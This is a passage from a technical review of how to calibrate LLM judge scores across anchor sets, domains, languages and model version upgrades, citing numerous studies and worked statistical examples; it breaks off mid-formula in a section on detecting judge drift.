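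The error that calibration removes can depend more on the task than on the method. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, a version of the equipercentile map ranked first overall, reducing the median error by 31% to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. It probably did better than in the essay trial partly because the ranking also counted how closely scores matched the human distribution. No method calibrated judges well on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own rubric. For methods fitted to all the data at once, ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%. An evaluator with several rubrics should therefore calibrate each separately before collecting many more anchors for a single combined correction.

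### How many anchors, and which ones?

Thirty anchors may be enough to correct individual grades, but comparing averages takes more, because an error in the offset doesn't average out over the targets. If the standard deviation is 160 points, the offset's standard error is 29 points with 30 anchors and 16 points with 100. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,000 anchors.

Using the same anchors for both judges greatly reduces the error in comparing them, because the human graders' errors cancel when one judge's offset is subtracted from the other's. When Sunkavalli compared successive versions of judges on the same essays, the score differences had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. With 100 shared anchors, the standard error of the average difference is therefore about 5 to 10 points.

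For a linear map, spread also matters. If the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the corrected score at $x$ has a standard error of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{n s_x^2}}$$

where $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the judge's anchor scores. Take 40 anchors, errors of one point and a target 3 points above the anchors' average. The standard error is 0.50 if $s_x$ is 1 and 0.25 if it is 2.5. This is a further reason to spread most of the anchors over the targets' range, with the rest near the pass mark.

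Relying on just the highest and lowest scores is a mistake, as Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, found. They calibrated judges that rated recorded conversations and measured how far, on average, scores would have to move to match the human distribution. Without calibration, the distance was about 0.70. Matching each judge's minimum and maximum to the human ones increased it for every anchor set, because two unusual scores determined the whole conversion. Matching the mean and standard deviation gave these distances:

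| Number of anchors | Chosen at random | Chosen using other judges' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Selecting anchors carefully helped most when there were few of them. Züfle and colleagues recommend a fixed set of 32 anchors to calibrate future judges. Their recommendation is for matching distributions, and 32 anchors could still leave too much uncertainty in a comparison of two averages.

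A fixed public set of anchors makes results from different teams comparable, but judges may have memorised it, so evaluators also need a private set. Sunkavalli tested for memorisation by giving judges the first 150 words of an essay and comparing their continuations with the real text, using newly generated essays as a control. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed signs of memorisation, but the test detects only near-verbatim recall. Sending private anchors to a hosted model reveals them to its provider, so evaluators should check how the provider uses submitted data.

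The final confidence interval should include the uncertainty from calibration. Suppose one judge grades 1,000 outputs from one chatbot and a second judge grades 1,000 from another. Each set of scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the chatbots' mean scores differ by 0.20 after correction. Ignoring calibration, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.11 to 0.29. If the correction comes from 50 anchors scored by both judges, and the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.7, including the calibration uncertainty widens the interval to −0.01 to 0.41. The evaluator can then no longer say which chatbot is better. For complicated corrections, the evaluator can resample both anchors and target outputs many times, refit the correction each time and see how much the result varies.

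### Rescoring and standardising

If the outputs still exist, rescoring them all with one judge is often affordable. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for some 110,000 calls, so 10,000 similar calls would cost about $42. Judges that write out their reasoning cost more, but many teams could still afford to use them.

Standardising each judge's scores needs no anchors or extra calls. The evaluator subtracts the judge's average and divides by its standard deviation. This can erase exactly the difference that the evaluation is meant to find. Suppose two judges use the scale identically, but judge B's chatbot is three points better:

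| | Raw scores | Average | Standardised scores | Standardised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, chatbot X | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Judge B, chatbot Y | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 |

Standardising scores is safe when the judges score the same outputs, or large random samples of them, because their averages should then differ only because the judges use the scale differently.

Correcting for a suspected bias can go wrong in the same way. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted a judge's choices for summary length in a dataset where longer summaries tended to get higher human scores (a correlation of .79). The judge's score for identifying the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43 because the adjustment removed part of the real difference in quality.

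### Pairwise comparison and the choice of baseline

Comparing outputs directly avoids the rating scale, but some judges do it badly. In Züfle and colleagues' study, two of the four models picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. One of them, Phi-4, identified the more successful conversation in 66.3% of pairs when it scored the two separately and in 50.0% when it compared them directly. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, did slightly better with direct comparison (64.8% against 62.8%).

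Comparing every system with a single baseline takes fewer judge calls than comparing every pair, but it makes the ranking depend on the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the correlation with a human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge. When the judges compared every pair, the choice of judge changed the correlation by up to 0.18. The strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 questions.

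A question is informative about two systems if the judge's verdicts on them against the baseline differ. On average, 45% of questions were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the best choice. Detecting that one system wins 55% of the informative questions takes 617 of them. This requires about 1,370 questions with o3 and 1,010 with o3-mini, both more than the benchmark contains. The researchers recommend using a mid-ranked baseline, or comparing all pairs if there are only two or three systems.

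This advice doesn't carry over to anchor items. An anchor that every judge gives the top score is uninformative for a similar reason, but a strong anchor that scores below the maximum is valuable, because anchors far apart in quality show how much a judge stretches or compresses its scale. The finding that the reference must suit the systems being compared does apply, so both baselines and anchors need updating as models improve.

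### Correcting with a human-labelled sample

If people can rate a random sample of each system's own outputs, the evaluator can correct the judge's average directly. One such method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the average human score as

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - x_j)$$

where the judge scores $N$ outputs and people also rate a random $n$ of them. This is a mean offset, with the system's own outputs serving as anchors. It needs neither response consistency nor vignette equivalence, because any bias the judge has towards these outputs also affects the sample. It corrects the system's average, but not individual scores.

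For pass/fail verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects the judge's pass rate $p$:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

$Se$ is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and $Sp$ is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. In simulations, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that intervals from both methods generally contained the true value as often as they should.

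*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing one correction between systems can create a false difference. Suppose 60% of each chatbot's answers are good, and the judge fails 90% of the bad answers from either. But it passes 90% of chatbot X's good answers and only 70% of chatbot Y's, perhaps because it prefers X's style. The raw pass rates are 58% and 46%. Correcting both with the average $Se$ of 80% gives 69% and 51%, so the gap grows from 12 points to 17 when it should be zero. Correcting each chatbot with its own labelled sample would give 60% for both.

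The calibration sample must also resemble the outputs being evaluated. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared Rogan–Gladen with a method that uses the judge's continuous scores and needs fewer labels. When the calibration sample had a different share of positive cases from the test data, the continuous method's error reached 0.14, while Rogan–Gladen's stayed below 0.007. But Rogan–Gladen is much noisier with a weak judge, because it divides by $Se + Sp - 1$, which is small for such a judge.

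The main drawback is the cost of human ratings, which was about 16 times that of judge scores in the same study. A good judge reduces the number of ratings needed, but *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that such corrections can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates.

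## Does a calibration made in one domain hold in another?

A correction that works for essays might fail on code for two reasons. The judge may be stricter about code, in which case an evaluator can recalibrate it. Or there may be no agreed sense in which an essay and a program are equally good, in which case recalibrating won't put their scores on one scale. Most of the evidence is about strictness, which can change a lot even between two sets of essays.

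### The same judges on two sets of essays

In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 219 points lower than Llama 3.3 70B did, a gap of about 22% of the scale. On the English essays, the two judges fell below the human raters by almost the same amount, with Sonnet averaging 18.4% of the range below and Llama 19.1%. An evaluator who raised Sonnet's English scores by 22% of the range to correct for the Portuguese gap would therefore put Sonnet above Llama by about 23% of the range.

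Which of two judges is harsher can also change within one language. Llama 4 Maverick was harsher than Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7% of the range on ASAP set 7, but Haiku was harsher by 16% on set 8. Changing the topic under the same rubric matters much less. Sunkavalli's variance estimates imply that a judge's severity varied across the eight Portuguese topics with a standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with 64 points between judges.

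To compare the two corpora, Sunkavalli expressed each judge's severity in standard deviations of the human scores. Between the Portuguese and English essays, severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations, depending on the judge, and the analysis flagged 5 of the 11 judges that graded both. On the Portuguese scale, 0.84 standard deviations is about 150 points out of 1000.

The corpora differ in language, rubric, scoring scale, student population, genre and how people graded them, and the judges may have seen one corpus more than the other in training. The comparison can't show which of these differences changed a judge's severity. If the human graders of one corpus were simply more generous, every judge's severity would appear to change by a similar amount, so that alone can't explain why the changes differed so much between judges.

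In a separate test that changed only the rubric format, the eleven judges regraded 125 of the Portuguese essays with a single overall score from 0 to 1000 instead of five competency scores. Their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, and for several judges the shift was as large as the flagged differences between corpora. The essays were the same, so language, students and genre can't explain the shifts. The test doesn't separate the effect of grading the whole essay at once from the effect of using a different set of possible scores. Both analyses were exploratory, but they are a good reason to recalibrate whenever the rubric changes, even if the subject stays the same.

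### Languages, universities and code

Translations allow a cleaner comparison because the content stays the same. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used a benchmark that professionals had translated from English into 22 languages. Four LLM judges rated the same responses in every language, and their average scores differed across languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish got some of the lowest. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores.

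The judges read the rubric in the language they were grading, so the translated rubric could have caused some of the difference. But Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in four reward models, which are trained to output a score without a rubric. These models usually picked the better of two responses in every language. Yet with the same cut-off for all languages, the share of responses they accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. On a safety test, one model accepted 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones.

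One remedy is a separate cut-off for each language, but this depends on the software identifying the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The model therefore applied the lower English cut-off to them, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%. Calibrating by subject has the same weakness for outputs that mix subjects, such as an essay that contains code.

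The gap between judges also depends on the task. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) had four judges score texts in 27 languages, most of them reference answers written by people. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores for summaries, 25.1% for question answering and 22.2% for maths. For translation it was 0.6%, or 4.8% when a dataset of machine translations of varying quality is excluded. These shares depend on how much the texts vary, so they don't measure the gaps directly.

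Mehrabi and colleagues also translated the judges' instructions from English into the language of the text. This raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, so a correction between the two judges based on the English instructions would be off by more than a point. Gemma's scores with the basic English prompt were unusually low, which may explain much of its increase.

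A calibration made at one university may not hold at another, even when both mark the same subject on the same scale. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested 27 prompts on psychology essays from three British universities that all mark in percentages but have different conventions. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to the human marks with the full rubric at one university and with no rubric at another. At each university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error 3.8 to 5.1 marks smaller than the worst, which was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark. Some of these differences are probably luck, because there were only about 50 essays per university and the best prompts were chosen and tested on the same essays.

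Zhang and Yang found that a judge can fail completely in one domain and still work in another. Mistral-Small 3.2 had given 93% of research proposals the same score. They then had it review 48 Python programs, half of them correct and half with a deliberately inserted bug. Its most common score made up 31% of the total, and its average scores for correct and buggy programs were 1.50 standard deviations apart, close to the previous version's 1.66. An evaluator therefore can't approve or reject a judge for code based on how it grades proposals. The result doesn't show that Mistral is a better judge of code in general, because the bugs may have been easier to spot than the flaws in the proposals. Zhang and Yang recommend repeating the anchor test in each domain.

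### Carrying a correction across eight domains

These studies show that scores shift, but most don't test what happens when someone reuses a correction. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tests this in eight domains, including maths, code and summarisation. Judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers checked most answers with fixed rules, such as whether a program passed its tests.

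One correction, Platt scaling, converts a judge's probability $s$ into

$$g(s) = \sigma(a\,\mathrm{logit}(s) + b)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(s)$ is the log-odds and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The offset $b$ corrects for severity and $a$ corrects for over- or underconfidence. Temperature scaling has no offset and adjusts only confidence. The table shows how often each correction made the probabilities less accurate than leaving them alone, over 448 combinations of judge, original domain and new domain:

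| Correction | Source of the labelled answers | Made accuracy worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from another domain | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another domain | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | 9% |

Platt scaling did better with 16 labels from the target domain than with 24 from another domain, so a shortage of labels can't be the main reason it transferred badly. Temperature scaling transferred much better, probably because these judges were overconfident in every domain, while their severity varied by domain.

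Each test in the table used only 24 answers, so the percentages are uncertain (the 95% interval for the 34% runs from 18% to 48%). The eight judges were also small models, and larger ones may gain even less from a correction fitted in another domain. With four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain reduced accuracy in 55% of cases. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less accurate on average, whereas 16 labels from the new domain helped.

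Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee a good correction without labels from the new domain or an assumption about it. Suppose a judge gives every answer in a new domain the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the answers are correct. The scores are the same in both cases, so any method must produce the same probability for both, and that probability will be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

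### When is an essay as good as a program?

Afrin and Shihab had correctness as a common standard for code and maths, because a program can be checked against its tests and a maths answer against the right number. Ratings of quality often have no such common standard. Translation gives two languages the same content, but an essay cannot be translated into a program. Every judge can score a set of essay anchors and a set of code anchors, but no item belongs to both sets.

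The scores can't show how the quality scale for programs lines up with the scale for essays. Suppose an evaluator has estimated the quality of every program and each judge's thresholds for programs. As in the models described earlier, adding 2 to all of these numbers leaves every predicted score unchanged, but it raises the programs' estimated quality by 2 units relative to the essays. Adding more judges doesn't help, because if ten judges all score the programs higher, either the programs are better or all ten are more lenient about code.

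An evaluator can assume that each judge's thresholds are the same in both domains and compare raw scores. Having two judges grade the same outputs in each domain partly tests this assumption. If the gap between their scores changes, as it did for Sonnet and Llama, at least one judge's thresholds must have changed. If the gap stays the same, both judges' thresholds may still have changed in the same way. Such shared shifts do happen, since Zhou and colleagues' judges largely gave generous scores to the same languages.

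Another approach is to tie each domain's anchors to an outside standard. In Lyu and Thompson's data, workers in 307 occupations used the same scale, on which 7 meant only just usable without edits. An evaluator could pick anchors that workers in each occupation rate 7 and see what score a judge gives them. This assumes that workers in every occupation mean the same thing by "usable". A civil engineer might reject a response over a small error that a copywriter would let pass, and then the workers' ratings wouldn't be comparable across occupations either.

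Expert ratings can also be too noisy. Lyu and Thompson compared halves of the ratings within occupations and estimated the reliability of the occupation averages at just 0.093, where 1 is perfect. An outside standard is more promising when the domains are similar and experts use the same detailed questions in each. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), judges answered questions about counselling skills such as paraphrasing, and a model trained on two of the corpora was tested on the third. Paraphrasing probably means much the same in all three, but it is less clear that "good" means the same for essays and code.

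The most cautious option is to report positions only within each domain. An evaluator could say that a chatbot's programs have moved from below the third code anchor to above it, without claiming that they are better than its essays. This assumes only that the calibration works within each domain. Averaging the positions into a single leaderboard score brings back the comparison between domains, because it counts a step up in code as much as a step up in essays.

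In this invented example, one judge gives a chatbot's essays and programs the same average score. The judge has also scored two sets of anchors in each domain:

| | Essays | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's average score | 6 | 6 |
| Average score of work that experts call just usable | 5 | 7 |
| Average score of typical second-year students' work | 7 | 4 |
| Chatbot compared with usable work | +1 | −1 |
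| Chatbot compared with students' work | −1 | +2 |

The chatbot is equally good at essays and programming if the judge's thresholds are the same in both domains, better at essays if the standard is usable work, and better at programming if the standard is how well students do. All three conclusions can be correct, because students may write usable essays well before they write usable programs. A company deciding which tasks to hand over would care about usability, while a university worried about cheating would care more about the comparison with students. The evaluator should choose the standard before seeing the scores.

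### What measurement invariance requires

Psychometricians call the general requirement measurement invariance. Two outputs of the same quality must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. The definition by William Meredith, which *Position* (2025), a critique of giving AI systems human tests, reproduces, amounts to

$$P(X \mid \xi, g) = P(X \mid \xi)$$

where $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the quality and $g$ is the group, which here is the domain. Once we know an output's quality, knowing its domain shouldn't change the score we expect.

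Weaker forms of invariance allow fewer comparisons. Under metric invariance, scores rise equally fast with quality in every group but can start from different levels. Suppose a judge scores English responses as $2 + 4q$ and Hindi ones as $2.5 + 4q$, where $q$ is quality. Improving quality by 0.25 adds one point in either language, so an evaluator can compare improvements. Comparing averages would still favour Hindi by half a point when quality is equal. If the Hindi scale were $2.5 + 2q$, the same improvement would add only half a point in Hindi, and comparing improvements would be misleading too.

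Partial invariance means that some parts of the measurement work the same way in both domains and others don't. Suppose a judge rates explanations of historical events and of programs on five criteria, and uses the scale identically for three of them, including clarity of wording. The evaluator can let the thresholds for the other two differ by domain and use the three stable criteria to link the scales. If all five criteria reflect the same underlying quality, the evaluator can then compare overall averages across the domains. If they measure separate qualities, the evaluator can compare only the three stable criteria, and so might learn which explanations are clearer but not which are better overall.

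The evaluator also needs a reason to believe that those three criteria are the stable ones. As with faulty anchors, the scores alone can't show whether they are. Experts who know both subjects could rate a sample from each, but they too would have to apply the same standard of clarity to history and to code.

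## Can scores be carried over when a judge is replaced by a newer model?

Educational testers faced this problem long before LLM judges existed, because the people who mark essays change from year to year. Their usual check is trend scoring, in which new raters mark a sample of old responses and testers compare the new marks with the originals. The responses are the same, so a consistent difference must come from the raters. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) points out that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another, even if the new engine is an improved version of the old one.

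*Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) describes a licensing test for teachers in which testers mixed the written answers of about 500 earlier candidates with the new answers, and new raters marked them all in the same way. The earlier candidates' average total fell by 0.84 points out of 114 on one form of the test and rose by 0.72 out of 113 on another. The new raters were harsher mainly on average answers on the first form, and more lenient on weak answers on the second.

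Drift in human scoring can be very small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, which summarises research from 2019, reports that rater drift in one programme added up to less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

Trend scoring can also produce false drift, depending on how testers choose the old responses. In an example from Donoghue and Sgammato, scores are either 1 or 2, and the new raters give a 2 to half of the responses at each old score. If the sample has equal numbers of old 1s and 2s, the average stays at 1.5. If 90% of the sample are old 2s, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the new raters look harsher. If 80% are old 1s, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same raters look more lenient. Testers can solve this with a second score from the original period, which shows how far scores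 would have moved without a change of raters. An evaluator replacing an LLM judge can choose the old outputs at random, or have the old judge grade the chosen ones again and compare the new judge's scores only with that second grading.

### Three version changes

Zhang and Yang did something similar with LLM judges in October 2026. They used 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, with soundness ratings and flaws identified by human reviewers. Of these, 48 served as anchors and the other 300 as ordinary proposals. Three pairs of open-weight models graded them: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Zhang and Yang fixed the proposals, model weights and main analyses in advance so that no judge could be changed during the study.

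They describe the score that version $v$ gives proposal $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the proposal's levels on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ contains the criteria's weights, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ turns the total into a score. A new version can differ in three ways. If only $b_v$ changes, the scale's origin moves but the proposals stay in the same order. If the relative weights change, some proposals swap places. If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost every proposal the same score.

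Each pair showed a different pattern. In the table, a positive shift means the newer version was stricter. The pool figures for Qwen and Gemma come from 220 of the 300 proposals.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors (standard deviations) | −0.31 | +0.30 | −0.65 |
| Shift on pool (standard deviations) | −0.33 | +0.11 | −0.45 |
| Distance between clean and flawed anchors (standard deviations) | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
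| Agreement between old and new order on pool (Kendall's tau) | .61 | .51 | .18 |
| Pairs of pool proposals tied under the new version | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Qwen's upgrade mostly moved the origin of its scale, making it more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool. Gemma's average shift on the pool was small enough to be due to chance, but that average combined large changes in opposite directions. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they rated highest. It also followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than any other judge in the study (a rank correlation of .59, against .29 to .35 for the others). An upgrade can therefore improve a judge while making its new scores hard to compare with its old ones.

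The new version of Mistral lost resolution. It hardly distinguished between proposals, giving 93% of the pool the same score, so its average is weak evidence that it is more lenient. It still wrote a different explanation for each proposal and listed more defects in flawed anchors than in clean ones, but it failed to turn this assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt raised the standard deviation of its anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. Changing the randomness of decoding made almost no difference. On code reviews, the new version kept its resolution.

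A judge that grades the same proposals twice will order them somewhat differently each time. Zhang and Yang measured this by having every version grade the pool again. For the two Qwen versions, agreement between runs of the same version was .70 and .68, only slightly higher than agreement between the versions. For Gemma, the figures were .70 and .82, well above the .51 between versions, so the evidence that the upgrade changed the order is much stronger. Agreement between runs of the old Mistral was just .34, so its scores were unreliable even before the upgrade.

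Zhang and Yang emphasise another result, that 59% of the proposals in Mistral's top 30% changed. This figure is less reliable because when nearly all scores are tied, the tie-breaking rule decides most of the top 30%. A later analysis in the same paper implies about 34%.

### Why one conversion was not enough

The simplest way to carry scores over is to convert them with a straight line, $s_{\text{new}} \approx \gamma s_{\text{old}} + \delta$. Zhang and Yang fitted this line to 24 anchors for Qwen and Gemma, and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average difference between versions on other proposals. The line failed this test for both models. For Qwen, it turned a shift of 0.18 standard deviations towards leniency into one of 0.20 towards strictness. For Gemma, it increased the difference from 0.06 to 0.74. The old Gemma had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, which was too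 narrow a range to estimate the slope.

Fitting the line to better anchors, 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool, typically removed 81% of the average difference between old and new scores for Qwen. For Gemma, the line still missed the two-thirds target in 77% of draws. Even a line fitted to the whole pool barely helped with individual proposals, reducing the standard deviation of the differences from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

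Gemma's upgrade reordered many proposals, and no single conversion from old scores to new ones can reproduce a changed order. A steeper line can lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones, but only if the old scores already separate the two groups, and the old Gemma's scores separated them poorly.

Much of the remaining spread for Qwen is probably noise, because the differences between its versions correlated at only .25 from one grading to the next, compared with .81 for Gemma. The failure to predict individual scores is therefore good evidence that the ranking changed between Gemma versions, but weak evidence that it changed between Qwen versions.

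Zhang and Yang also tested whether the difference arose because the newer versions had more knowledge. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal reduced the difference by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and irrelevant facts reduced it at least as much. However, the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers found, so the versions' knowledge of the rest could still have differed.

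### Which assumption fails?

Zhang and Yang do not discuss response consistency or vignette equivalence, so applying their results to these assumptions is a matter of interpretation.

If response consistency holds, a conversion learned from anchors should also work for ordinary proposals of the same quality. Qwen's shifts fit this, since they were nearly equal on the anchors and the pool. Gemma's shift was almost three times as large on the anchors as on the pool. At least one Gemma version may have treated anchors differently, but the shift also depended on quality, so the gap could come from different shares of weak and strong proposals in the two sets. An evaluator could separate these explanations by comparing anchors with ordinary proposals of the same quality.

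The evidence against vignette equivalence is stronger. Another LLM compared the old and new versions' explanations for proposals whose scores had changed by at least one point. It judged that the two versions gave the same assessment but a different score in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most other cases, the two versions seem to have perceived different strengths or flaws, so they differed in more than how they used the scale. No person checked this LLM's classifications, and a judge's explanation may not reflect what determined its score.

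Recognising a proposal could also change what a judge bases its score on, because the judge may draw on results from the published paper that the proposal doesn't mention. The old Qwen correctly named the title of 12% of the proposals it was tested on, and the new one 29%. The shift in scores between the Qwen versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger for recognised proposals, but these were also older and more highly rated. Rewriting proposals to disguise them cut recognition from 29% to 3%, but the effect on scores was too uncertain to show whether recognition had caused the larger shift.

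### Testing a new version before using it

Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 judge calls and asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of its scores are the same, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Do not use the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself | Rescore the outputs or keep the old judge |
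| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree about accepting more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate |

The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, where the two disagreed on 12.5% of acceptance decisions, and the test indicated that the scores should be calibrated. On the pool, the shift grew to 0.73 standard deviations and disagreement to 33%. Isotonic regression fitted on the anchors reduced disagreement on the pool to 19%. DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than v4-flash, and the test again indicated calibration, but the researchers did not check this result on the pool.

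The trial on the GPT pair applied only the table's thresholds for resolution and acceptance decisions. The two versions' orderings agreed with each other at .85, which is lower than each version's agreement with itself (.89 and .92). Under the second question, this gap means the evaluator should have rescored the outputs. Qwen would also fail this question, even though its main change was in the origin. As written, the rule calls for rescoring after any drop in agreement, however small, so it needs a minimum drop based on how much reordering the evaluation can tolerate.

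A small set of anchors can be enough for this diagnosis if it includes both clean and flawed items. For Qwen and Gemma, resampled sets of 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94% of the time. Results close to a threshold need more anchors, as the GPT pair showed.

GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, so these results don't cover frontier models released since. They also give no reliable way to predict the next shift. Of the five new versions, two were clearly more lenient than their predecessors, one was clearly stricter, and a fourth had stopped working as a judge of proposals. An evaluator moving to a newer model therefore has to measure how that change affects scores.

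### Five upgrades on an essay scale

Sunkavalli's essay audit includes five more version changes, measured on the Portuguese essays. Positive numbers mean that the newer version was more lenient:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (0–1000 scale) | Change in weighted kappa with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +.025 to +.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −.128 to −.090 |
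| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −.021 to −.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +.122 to +.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −.013 to +.030 |

All five shifts were too large to be chance. Sonnet became more lenient in one upgrade and much stricter in the next, so even within a single model family, past shifts are a poor guide to the next one. Sunkavalli accessed the models through one hosting platform, and changes in the platform's software may have contributed to the shifts.

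Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity changed. An evaluator could therefore notice many upgrades by tracking kappa, but kappa doesn't give the size or direction of the shift in severity.

Comparing the two versions directly is more efficient and needs no human scores. The evaluator has both grade the same essays and applies a paired t-test to the differences. With 20 essays, this test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point Opus shift took about 100 essays to detect reliably. With only 20 essays, even the smallest standard deviation in the study, 47 points, gives the average difference a standard error of 10.5 points, so a true shift of 19 points is less than two standard errors from zero.

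Accuracy at choosing the better of two answers is less useful for this purpose. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring versions or sizes of judges in 18 tests, mostly on pairs of answers. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two changes were significant, both from the 1.7-billion- to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They found no reliable difference in the nine tests of neighbouring MiniMax releases, where accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points. The MiniMax releases could still score answers differently, because a judge that lowers both scores in a pair by two points picks the same winner, and two judges with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

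### Errors add up over several versions

Detecting a shift takes fewer essays than correcting it precisely. When Sunkavalli calibrated Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 human-scored essays, the false decline of 133 points shrank to 0.1 on average. Individual calibrations would still have varied with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so 95% of them would fall within about 13 points of the truth.

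Suppose an evaluator replaces the judge four times and links each version only to the one before. If the four errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 6.6 points, the total error has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{4 \times 6.6^2} = 13.2$$

The 95% range is now about 26 points either way. Using four times as many anchors at each link would halve these figures.

The errors are independent if the evaluator uses a new random set of anchors for every link. If all five versions grade the same anchors, the intermediate averages cancel:

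$$(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1) + (\bar{x}_3 - \bar{x}_2) + (\bar{x}_4 - \bar{x}_3) + (\bar{x}_5 - \bar{x}_4) = \bar{x}_5 - \bar{x}_1$$

The result is the same as comparing the first and last versions directly, so upgrades in between add no error. A core set that every version grades is therefore worth keeping, even if the evaluator adds other anchors over time.

Averaging does not cancel biases in the same direction. If each link is 5 points too lenient, a chain of four is 20 points too lenient, although no single link would look unusual. Liao and colleagues give a similar warning about licensing tests, where a series of small scoring shifts can substantially change the standard for passing.

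### Has the judge changed, or the system?

Hosted models can also change without an announcement. A company that monitors its chatbot with an LLM judge may then see scores fall and not know whether the chatbot or the judge caused the drop. To find out, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixes human-scored anchors into the stream of new outputs. The chatbot cannot affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores for them change consistently, the judge must have changed.

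For each anchor, Li puts the judge's score $y$ and the human score $h$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates $g = (y - h + 1)/2$. The average of $g$ before monitoring starts is $q_0$. The test works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher. Starting from 1, the gambler's wealth is multiplied after each anchor by

$$1 + \lambda(q_0 - g)$$

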